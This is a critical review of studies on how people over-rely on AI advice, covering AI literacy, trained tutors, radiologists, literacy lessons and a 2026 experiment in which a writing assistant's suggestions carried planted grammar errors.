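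Students who rated their AI literacy higher accepted less of ChatGPT's wrong advice, while students who had used generative AI more often accepted more of it. In Ren's analysis, which adjusted each result for the other, students one standard deviation above average in literacy had about 19% lower odds of accepting a wrong answer, and those one standard deviation above average in past use had about 20% higher odds. These differences could cancel out among people who use AI heavily and also rate their literacy highly.

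This may still be consistent with the idea that people who know about AI are overconfident with it, because Ren measured different things. Ren's literacy questions were about whether students could evaluate AI outputs, detect unsupported claims and understand AI's basic limitations. That is closer to knowing where a system fails than to the technical understanding that went with overestimates in the ChatGPT studies. Ren's outcome was also different: the number of wrong answers that students accepted.

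The three questions made the largest difference in the experiment. Students who had to answer them accepted 39.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 62.4% for students who had only ChatGPT. Like Buçinca's cognitive forcing functions, the questions made people think without telling them anything about the system.

Ren's published figures are inconsistent. For every 100 tasks that students did with ChatGPT alone, ChatGPT was right on about 66 and wrong on 34, and students gave the same final answer as ChatGPT on 59. If they accepted 62.4% of the wrong answers, or about 21, they followed its right answers only 38 times. Each task had a single right answer, so a student could be right only by following right advice (38 tasks) or rejecting wrong advice (13 tasks). That allows at most 51 right answers per 100 tasks, but Ren reports 72. The figures for the group that answered the three questions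 have the same problem. At least one of the numbers must be wrong, and the study deserves little weight until someone finds out which.

### Trained tutors and wrong labels

Research on task expertise has a clearer outcome measure, because the experimenter can count which wrong answers people follow. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from an online recruitment site. Everyone read a short guide, with examples, to effective praise, which refers to the student's effort on a specific task rather than just "good job". They then judged whether tutors' messages to students were effective praise.

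Each person judged 20 messages without AI and 20 with each of four versions of AI help. In the simplest version, GPT-4 labelled the message as effective or not. The others added a written reason, highlighted the relevant words, or did both. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80%.

When shown only labels, tutors accepted 66.0% of the wrong ones, while the other participants accepted 75.5%. The difference is statistically reliable and, taken alone, suggests that expertise reduces over-reliance.

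The table converts the researchers' averages into errors per 100 decisions.

| | Errors where the AI was right | Errors where the AI was wrong | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no AI | 20.1 | 10.3 | 30.4 |
| Tutors, label | 16.5 | 13.2 | 29.7 |
| Tutors, label and written reason | 12.5 | 15.0 | 27.5 |
| Others, no AI | 17.8 | 10.7 | 28.6 |
| Others, label | 10.7 | 15.1 | 25.8 |
| Others, label and written reason | 9.2 | 15.9 | 25.1 |

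(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Tutors made fewer errors when the label was wrong but more when it was right, and because it was usually right, they made more errors overall. At these rates of following advice, the tutors would have made fewer errors overall than the other group only if the AI had been right less than about 57% of the time. Both groups made more errors than the AI alone, which made 20 per 100.

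The two percentages also overstate the harm the labels did, because many people who agreed with a wrong label would have made that mistake anyway. Without AI, tutors got 51.6% of the same kinds of messages wrong, and the other participants got 53.6% wrong. The wrong labels raised the error rate on these messages by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for the others.

Written reasons made people follow more of the AI's labels, both right and wrong. When the label came with a reason, tutors followed 75.0% of the wrong ones, up from 66.0%, and the others followed 79.7%, up from 75.5%. The gap between the two groups fell by about half, and they no longer differed reliably. Highlighting had no clear effect on over-reliance. Neither kind of explanation made people reliably more accurate, and people took longer over each message. Tutors took about 10 seconds when they read a reason, up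 from 6.

However, the tutors were experts only in a loose sense. Without AI they were right 69.6% of the time and the others 71.4%, so their training gave them no measurable advantage at this task. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when people are better at a task than their colleagues. The tutors may have rejected more advice because they felt qualified to judge it. They were also much younger, 22 on average against 39, and this or another difference between the groups could have contributed to the result. Chen and colleagues also ensured that the AI was right on the first five messages in every version, which may have encouraged trust in both groups.

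Rejecting good advice can be as dangerous as accepting bad advice. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

### Experience in medicine

Radiologists are a better test of expertise because they spend years reading images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

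| Experience | Rated correctly | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, although they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the AI handled well could easily conclude that experience made no difference.

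*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI outputs. We should expect this if h matters. An experienced radiologist reading a mammogram often has her own opinion to compare with the AI's suggestion. A beginner may suspect that the suggestion is wrong but have no better answer.

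Experience isn't randomly assigned either. Doctors who read images badly may leave the specialty, so the most experienced radiologists are partly those who were good enough to stay. Older radiologists may also have trained before AI was common and trust it less for that reason. But these comparisons avoid the problem of self-reported knowledge, because years of practice are easy to verify. They also avoid differences in AI use during the experiment, since every radiologist rated the same number of mammograms with the same kind of help.

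### Teaching AI literacy

Some researchers expect doctors to use AI better if they first learn about it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors also receive AI-literacy training. But comparing a study that included training with one that did not is weak evidence, because the doctors, cases and AI systems probably differed too.

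In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave erroneous advice from a language model to physicians who had AI training. Such a trial can show how far bad advice misleads trained physicians, but it would also need a randomly chosen group of untrained physicians to show whether the training protected them or made them more trusting.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned AI lessons to members of the public. One group spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated sample answers and chose the replies people would prefer. Each choice raised or lowered a score, as it would for a real model. A control group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI. The final sample was 274 people.

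Participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to a children's charity, give up money for no particular reason, or choose certain hotels, depending on their group.

Compared with the video, the interactive lesson raised self-reported AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 on a scale from 10 to 70 and lowered the chatbot's odds of persuading someone by 42%. If the chatbot persuaded half of the people who watched the video, for example, it would persuade about 37% of those who took the lesson. The true reduction in odds could be anywhere from about 4% to 65%.

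The experiment by Fan and colleagues is the best evidence in this section that teaching people how AI works can protect them. The researchers assigned the lesson at random, so people who were already sceptical could not choose their group. Participants rated their own literacy, but the main result does not depend on those ratings because the researchers recorded people's decisions.

However, people can become harder to persuade without making fewer errors. Refusing to give money to a manipulative chatbot is clearly sensible, but someone who declines to help a children's charity has neither made a mistake nor avoided one. The lesson reduced the chatbot's success in all three situations, including the charitable one. Fan and colleagues accept that the lesson may have built general resistance instead of helping people tell good requests from bad ones. Participants also knew that the money was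 imaginary.

It is also unclear whether literacy protected people. Those who reported higher AI literacy were no less likely to be persuaded, and the researchers found no sign that the rise in literacy explained the lesson's effect. Trust didn't explain it either, since it fell by about the same amount in both groups. The questionnaire may have missed the knowledge that mattered. But the lesson also contained examples of manipulation, had participants produce persuasive messages, and showed how language models use emotional appeals. People may have resisted the chatbot because they had just seen the techniques it used, in which case a lesson on persuasion might have worked just as well without explaining how language models learn.

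Researchers have rarely tested what people do after AI-literacy lessons. According to Fan and colleagues, most evaluations of AI-literacy tools only ask people how literate they feel. In 2022, Chiang and Yin studied the more useful question of how lessons on machine learning affect laypeople's reliance on a model's predictions. Such a study has to count both the good advice people reject and the bad advice they accept.

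## The 2026 writing-assistant experiment

In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, it was often unclear whether someone who gave in to the chatbot had made a mistake. Rismani and colleagues, a team from McGill University and Microsoft Research, used errors that would be wrong in anyone's letter, such as a verb that disagrees with its subject. They tested whether teaching people how a system works changes how many mistakes they make with it. They randomly chose who received the lesson, checked whether people had learned it, and counted errors in the finished work, as any test of the causal reading must.

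### The participants and the two videos

The researchers wanted people with few preconceptions about how writing assistants work. Of the 295 people who filled in a screening form, 72 qualified. They had written cover letters before, used English every day for work or study, were at most slightly familiar with AI writing assistants, and rated their own understanding of them as fair or worse. Forty-eight came in to take part, 24 for each video. They were about 24 years old on average, and two-thirds were women.

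The assistant was a modified version of CoAuthor, an open-source writing program. A writer types in the main editor, presses Tab to see up to five possible continuations, and inserts one or ignores them all. The researchers added an Instruction Box, where the writer could type a request such as "use positive language".

After a short demonstration, the functional group watched a video of 3 minutes 58 seconds on how to use these features. The structural group's video also explained how the assistant works and lasted 8 minutes 54 seconds. Everyone then tried out the program, had a chance to ask questions, and took a seven-question quiz.

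The task was to write a letter applying for a customer service job at an invented company. Participants aimed for about 300 words and included at least one personal experience. They had 15 minutes, or 20 if they asked for more time.

### Where the errors came from

Each time a participant pressed Tab, the program went through four steps.

1. It sent the participant's recent text, with any instruction placed in front, to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model suited to completing sentences.
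2. The model returned 15 possible continuations.
3. The program removed duplicates and blocked content, and picked five of the rest at random.
4. In a second request, it told the model to rewrite two of the five with exactly one grammar or spelling mistake, near the beginning.

To take an invented example, a suggestion might begin "My experience have taught me". The researchers chose mistakes like this because they are easy to fix and people rarely disagree about them.

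The structural video covered a simplified version of the first three steps but apparently not the fourth, which produced the planted errors. The researchers could not explain that step without spoiling the experiment, because someone who knew about it could have read the first few words of each suggestion and picked one of the three without errors. The structural group therefore learned more about the assistant in general but nothing more about why it made errors.

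The third step may even have misled viewers. The program filtered out blocked content and duplicates, not bad grammar. A viewer who heard that it filtered its suggestions could easily have assumed that it had checked them.

### What the researchers predicted

Rismani and colleagues expected the structural group to use the assistant more actively than the functional group. They predicted that these participants would ask for more suggestions, accept a larger share of them, edit them more afterwards and write more instructions, while typing just as much of the letter themselves. They also expected this group's letters to have fewer grammatical errors and higher quality ratings, and the group to accept fewer flawed suggestions. Finally, they expected these participants to find the assistant easier to use and more useful, think better of their letters, and feel more in control of the writing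 and more like its authors.

The reasoning was that people who know how a system works can steer it, as Kulesza's music listeners seemed to do. A pilot with eight people had also matched this expectation. Flawed suggestions made up 22% of the suggestions the functional group accepted and 11% of those the structural group accepted.

### What people learned

The quiz confirmed that the longer video had taught people something. The table shows the share of each group that answered correctly.

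| Question | Functional group | Structural group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does CoAuthor rely on AI? | 100% | 79% |
| 2–4. How to use it (average of three questions) | 99% | 97% |
| 5. Does it filter the model's suggestions before showing them? | 21% | 79% |
| 6. Does it suggest likely continuations of the last sentence? | 75% | 92% |
| 7. Does a different model read the Instruction Box? | 25% | 67% |
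| Average score out of 7 | 5.17 | 6.08 |

Only the longer video covered the last three questions. On those three, the structural group averaged about 2.4 correct answers and the functional group about 1.2. Most of the functional group guessed or worked out the answer to question 6, so the reliable differences come from questions 5 and 7. The structural group had learned that the program filters its suggestions and that the same model handles both the letter and the instructions, but neither fact would help anyone notice a wrong verb.

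On the first question, however, the structural group did worse. Five of its 24 members did not correctly answer that CoAuthor relies on AI, while nobody in the functional group got this wrong. The researchers suspect that the five misread the question, which contained a "not", because everyone showed in the interviews that they knew CoAuthor used AI.

### More mistakes in the letters

To measure the error rate, the researchers ran each finished letter through Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, and divided the number of corrections it proposed by the number of words. They also counted the flawed suggestions each person accepted. The table gives the averages per 300-word letter where that makes them easier to read.

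| | Functional group | Structural group |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections per 300 words | 4.8 | about 7 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Flawed share of all accepted suggestions | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Requests for suggestions per 300 words | 21 | 22 |
| Suggestions accepted, as a share of requests | 65% | 69% |
| Accepted text deleted soon afterwards | 17% | 18% |
| Instructions per 300 words | 8.4 | 7.2 |
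| Share of the letter that the writer typed | 61% | 58% |

The difference in corrections was statistically significant (t(46) = −2.316) and was 0.67 standard deviations in size. The estimate of "about 7" is based on the assumption that corrections per letter varied as much in the structural group as in the functional group. If so, the difference is about two more corrections per letter.

The groups also differed in how many flawed suggestions they accepted per word they wrote (p = .015, meaning a difference at least this large would arise by chance 1.5% of the time if the videos had no effect). They did not differ significantly in the share of accepted suggestions that were flawed (p = .084).

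Neither group accepted suggestions blindly. Two of every five suggestions were flawed, so picking at random would have meant accepting a flawed one 40% of the time. The structural group accepted flawed suggestions at a little over half that rate, and the functional group at a little over a third of it. Interviews also showed that participants noticed the assistant's mistakes. Some said they avoided flawed suggestions, or accepted them and removed the wrong part. Nobody described leaving a mistake in on purpose.

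The structural group accepted more flawed suggestions mostly because it chose worse ones, not because it accepted more suggestions overall. Multiplying the average number of requests by the average acceptance rate gives about 14 accepted suggestions per letter in the functional group and 15 in the structural group. If 22.6% of the functional group's 14 accepted suggestions had been flawed, as in the structural group, it would have accepted about 3.1 flawed suggestions per letter, close to the structural group's total. This calculation is approximate because it uses group averages.

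Most of the corrections in the functional group's letters had nothing to do with the planted errors. Even if participants had left every flawed suggestion unchanged, those suggestions would have accounted for only 1.8 of the 4.8 corrections, assuming Grammarly proposed one correction for each. The others must have come from participants' own sentences, the model's ordinary suggestions, or Grammarly's style rules for commas. The published results don't track individual planted errors, so we can't tell how many remained in the finished letters.

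### What stayed the same

None of the last five rows of the table shows a reliable difference, but a study of this size can miss real differences between the groups. The published averages are compatible with the longer video having raised the acceptance rate by as much as 14 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 7.

The measure of editing also misses late corrections, because it counts only text that people deleted within 20 recorded editing actions of accepting a suggestion. If a writer proofread the whole letter in the last two minutes, most of her corrections would not count. The groups could therefore have had undetected differences in how carefully they proofread, which would directly affect the number of errors in the finished letters.

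Two of the researchers rated the letters from 1 to 5 for relevance to the job, flow, and tone. The structural group scored slightly higher on relevance (3.83 against 3.67) and slightly lower on flow (3.96 against 4.04) and tone (4.04 against 4.17), but none of the differences was reliable. The extra mistakes evidently did not make the letters much worse in other respects, though some employers might still reject a letter over a spelling mistake.

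Participants in both groups felt in control of their letters and that they had written them, with average ownership scores of 3.95 and 3.93 out of 5. Their reasons had little to do with how the model worked. They said they could decide when to ask for a suggestion, ignore the ones they disliked, and erase anything they had accepted.

The structural group found the assistant easier to use, rating it 4.38 out of 5 against 3.88. This difference was significant on its own (p = .022), but the researchers had tested five measures of people's experience, which raised the chance that at least one would look significant by accident. They therefore required a p-value below .01, which this result did not meet. Their abstract still presents the higher usability rating as a finding.

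### How much weight the result can bear

Some of the tests were one-sided, meaning they checked for a difference in only one direction. The researchers had predicted fewer corrections in the structural group, so a one-sided test of that prediction cannot give a significant result if the structural group has more, however large the gap. The result should be judged by the usual two-sided test, and it is significant there, with a p-value of about .025.

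That is respectable for a single test, but this was one of about 14 planned comparisons: five of behaviour, one of corrections, three of rated quality and five of people's experience. If the videos had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one result at .025 or lower. However, corrections were the researchers' stated measure of whether the lesson reduced errors, and they did not choose it after seeing the results.

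The acceptance figures are less secure. Rismani and colleagues describe them as exploratory, meaning that they examined them to understand the unexpected result in the letters, and they did not correct for the number of tests. Yet in the pilot they had used one of these measures, the share of accepted suggestions that were flawed, to decide how many people to recruit. The main experiment found no significant difference on that measure. It did find a significant difference in the number of flawed suggestions accepted per word, which counts the same acceptances in a different way.

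The functional group also had more native English speakers than the structural group (16 versus 10). Randomly dividing 48 people can easily produce such an imbalance, but it matters a great deal in a study of grammatical errors. When the researchers included native language in the analysis, the effect of the video was no longer significant for either acceptance measure (p = .132 for the flawed share and p = .073 for flawed suggestions per word). They also used a different kind of test for this analysis, but that does not explain the change, at least for the flawed share, because an ordinary t-test on the published averages, which ignores language, gives a p-value of about .05.

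Native language had no significant effect on either measure. With 48 people, this is weak evidence that it didn't matter, and the result covers only the suggestions people accepted. The researchers report no such check for corrections in the finished letters, where a writer's English should matter most because participants typed about 60% of the text themselves.

Language is unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could easily explain enough of it to leave the rest in doubt. The structural group had 25 percentage points more non-native speakers. By a rough calculation, non-native speakers would have to need about eight more corrections per letter than native speakers to explain the whole gap of two corrections, which is hard to believe when the functional group averaged fewer than five in total. But if they needed just two more, language would account for half a correction, and the remaining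 gap would probably not be significant.

The pilot results went in the opposite direction. If the eight pilot participants were split evenly between the groups, adding them to the main experiment shrinks the gap in flawed acceptances from 8 percentage points to about 5. Combining the two is not strictly fair, because the pilot may have used earlier versions of the videos, and eight people are too few to overturn a study of 48. But the pilot shows how much results can vary when each person accepts only a dozen or so suggestions.

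If letters varied as much as assumed before, the main experiment is compatible with the longer video having added anything from about a quarter of a correction per letter to nearly four. If the effect is real, the estimate of two extra corrections per letter is probably too large. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, because a smaller difference would not have reached significance.

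The researchers do not report whether people who scored higher on the quiz made more errors than others who watched the same video, so the experiment offers no direct evidence that individuals who understand the system better make more errors.

The researchers write that the pattern suggests a subtle shift in how people used the system, not "strong causal effects of structural understanding." They note that a video captures someone's mental model at one moment, that participants probably absorbed the explanation to different degrees, and that people might behave differently if the assistant had no deliberate errors.

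### Why the longer video might have led to more errors

If the effect is real, the cause may be overtrust, as Rismani and colleagues suggest, with the lesson acting as a cue that the assistant is competent. We would then expect the structural group to trust the assistant more, accept more suggestions of every kind and edit them less. The group's higher rating for ease of use fits this explanation loosely, as does its slightly stronger agreement that the suggestions were free of errors (an average of 2.13 out of 5, compared with 1.71 in the functional group, p = .072). But the structural group accepted only slightly more suggestions overall and edited them just as much. The published survey also contains no question about trust, so the researchers could not check whether the lesson increased it.

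People don't always trust a system they find easy to use. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), participants tried an AI system for reviewing scientific literature and rated it as usable. After a short session, 22 of the 63 participants said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. However, these were stated intentions, and trust had the lowest average rating of the qualities the study measured.

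A narrower version of this explanation is that people felt reassured because they had heard that the program filters its suggestions. If so, the 19 people in the structural group who answered question 5 correctly should have accepted more flawed suggestions than the other five. The five people in the functional group who believed in the filter should also have accepted more than the rest of their group. This version would be easier to test because the researchers already have the data, though the numbers are tiny.

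The researchers also propose that the structural group may have paid more attention to the content of suggestions than to their grammar. Someone who has just learned how her opening sentence shapes the continuation might check how well each suggestion fits that sentence and miss a verb error. She would then accept about as many suggestions as anyone else but more of the flawed ones, which is roughly what happened. A few people in the structural group also wrote fuller instructions, such as asking the assistant to include their work in higher education and mental health, while people in the functional group tended to write a few keywords. This explanation resembles the information overload that researchers suspected among people who saw the apartment-pricing formula, but here people would be attending to the wrong thing rather than to too many things.

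If these writers were paying more attention to content, their letters should have been more relevant and better organised. The letters were rated slightly higher for relevance but slightly lower for flow, which is little evidence of more attention to content. But the true gain in relevance could be as large as 0.7 points on the five-point scale, so the possibility can't be ruled out.

The longer video may have tired people, since it required about five more minutes of concentration just before a quiz and a timed writing task. Tired people should make more careless mistakes of every kind. There is a hint of this in the quiz, where five people misread question 1, and the researchers list the longer video among the possible reasons. Someone who overlooks a "not" in a quiz might also overlook a wrong verb in a suggestion. If so, those five people should have written some of the letters with the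 most errors, which the researchers could also check. However, five minutes is not very long, and the structural group did as well as the functional group on the other easy questions. Tired people would also be less likely to write longer instructions or to find the program easier to use.

Participants may also have accepted errors without any failure of oversight. The researchers suggest that people may have sensibly put speed and fluency ahead of polish, since mistakes in everyday writing rarely do serious harm. This could well explain why both groups accepted some flawed suggestions, because no employer was going to read the letters and time was short. People in real jobs behave similarly. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a newsroom where creators used an AI tool to turn news stories into short videos. An editor attributed 11 of 15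 major errors and 15 of 19 minor ones to the tool. The creators knew how to write news, but they had accepted all of these errors and filmed the videos with them.

The two groups in the cover letter experiment had the same task and time limit, so trading polish for speed could explain the difference between them only if the structural group's longer video made people more willing to make that trade. We would then expect the structural group to finish sooner, put less effort into editing, and do as well as the functional group when errors have consequences for them. The groups did not differ in editing, and the published results do not compare how long they took. The researchers chose cover letters partly because small errors in them can lose someone an interview.

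Finally, the lesson contained nothing about the planted errors, which is the best explanation for why it did not help. This explanation fits Kieras's experiments, where people benefited from knowing the panel's wiring but not clearly from knowing its invented physics. But it predicts equal numbers of errors in the two groups, so an increase in the structural group would need another cause, such as a false belief that the filter removes mistakes.

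A lesson about the assistant's errors would not necessarily have worked better. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues taught people the patterns in a language model's failures. The lesson helped people anticipate when the model was likely to be wrong, but it did not make people and model more accurate together. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) varied what members of the public learned about an AI system that predicts skin cancer, including its limitations, before they used it. The information about limitations had inconsistent effects on how much people trusted individual predictions.

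The cover letter writers also needed such a lesson less than most users would. They had already noticed that the assistant made mistakes, and every mistake was on the screen. To catch the mistakes, they had to read each suggestion carefully, and it isn't obvious that any explanation of a language model would help with that.

Of these explanations, a shift of attention towards content best fits the pattern of acceptances, because people made worse choices about what to accept without clearly accepting more. Overtrust remains possible, since the experiment could have missed a moderate rise in acceptance. But chance, together with the difference in native language, could still have produced most of the gap, and the evidence for either psychological explanation is too weak to rule that out.

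### Later work

The experiment appeared at a conference in April 2026, and no replication or published reply seems to have followed by early October. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing in online mental health support, cites the experiment but does not repeat it.

Other researchers have planted errors in AI writing tools for different reasons. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing projects, three of which contained deliberate errors. They generally judged the projects with errors less accurately than the ones without. So people can overlook planted mistakes in AI writing without having watched a video about how the AI works, and the functional group's letters also contained many mistakes.

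*Think Before You Accept* (2026) tests whether students accept fewer flawed suggestions when they have to justify each decision in writing. Every student's AI suggestions followed the same plan, with four sound and four flawed. This makes the students easier to compare than the people in the cover letter experiment, whose suggestions depended on what they had written so far. It also lets researchers count both the sound suggestions that students rejected and the flawed ones they accepted. But the students differed in how they had to respond to the suggestions, not in what they knew about the AI, so the experiment can't confirm or refute the finding about the longer video.
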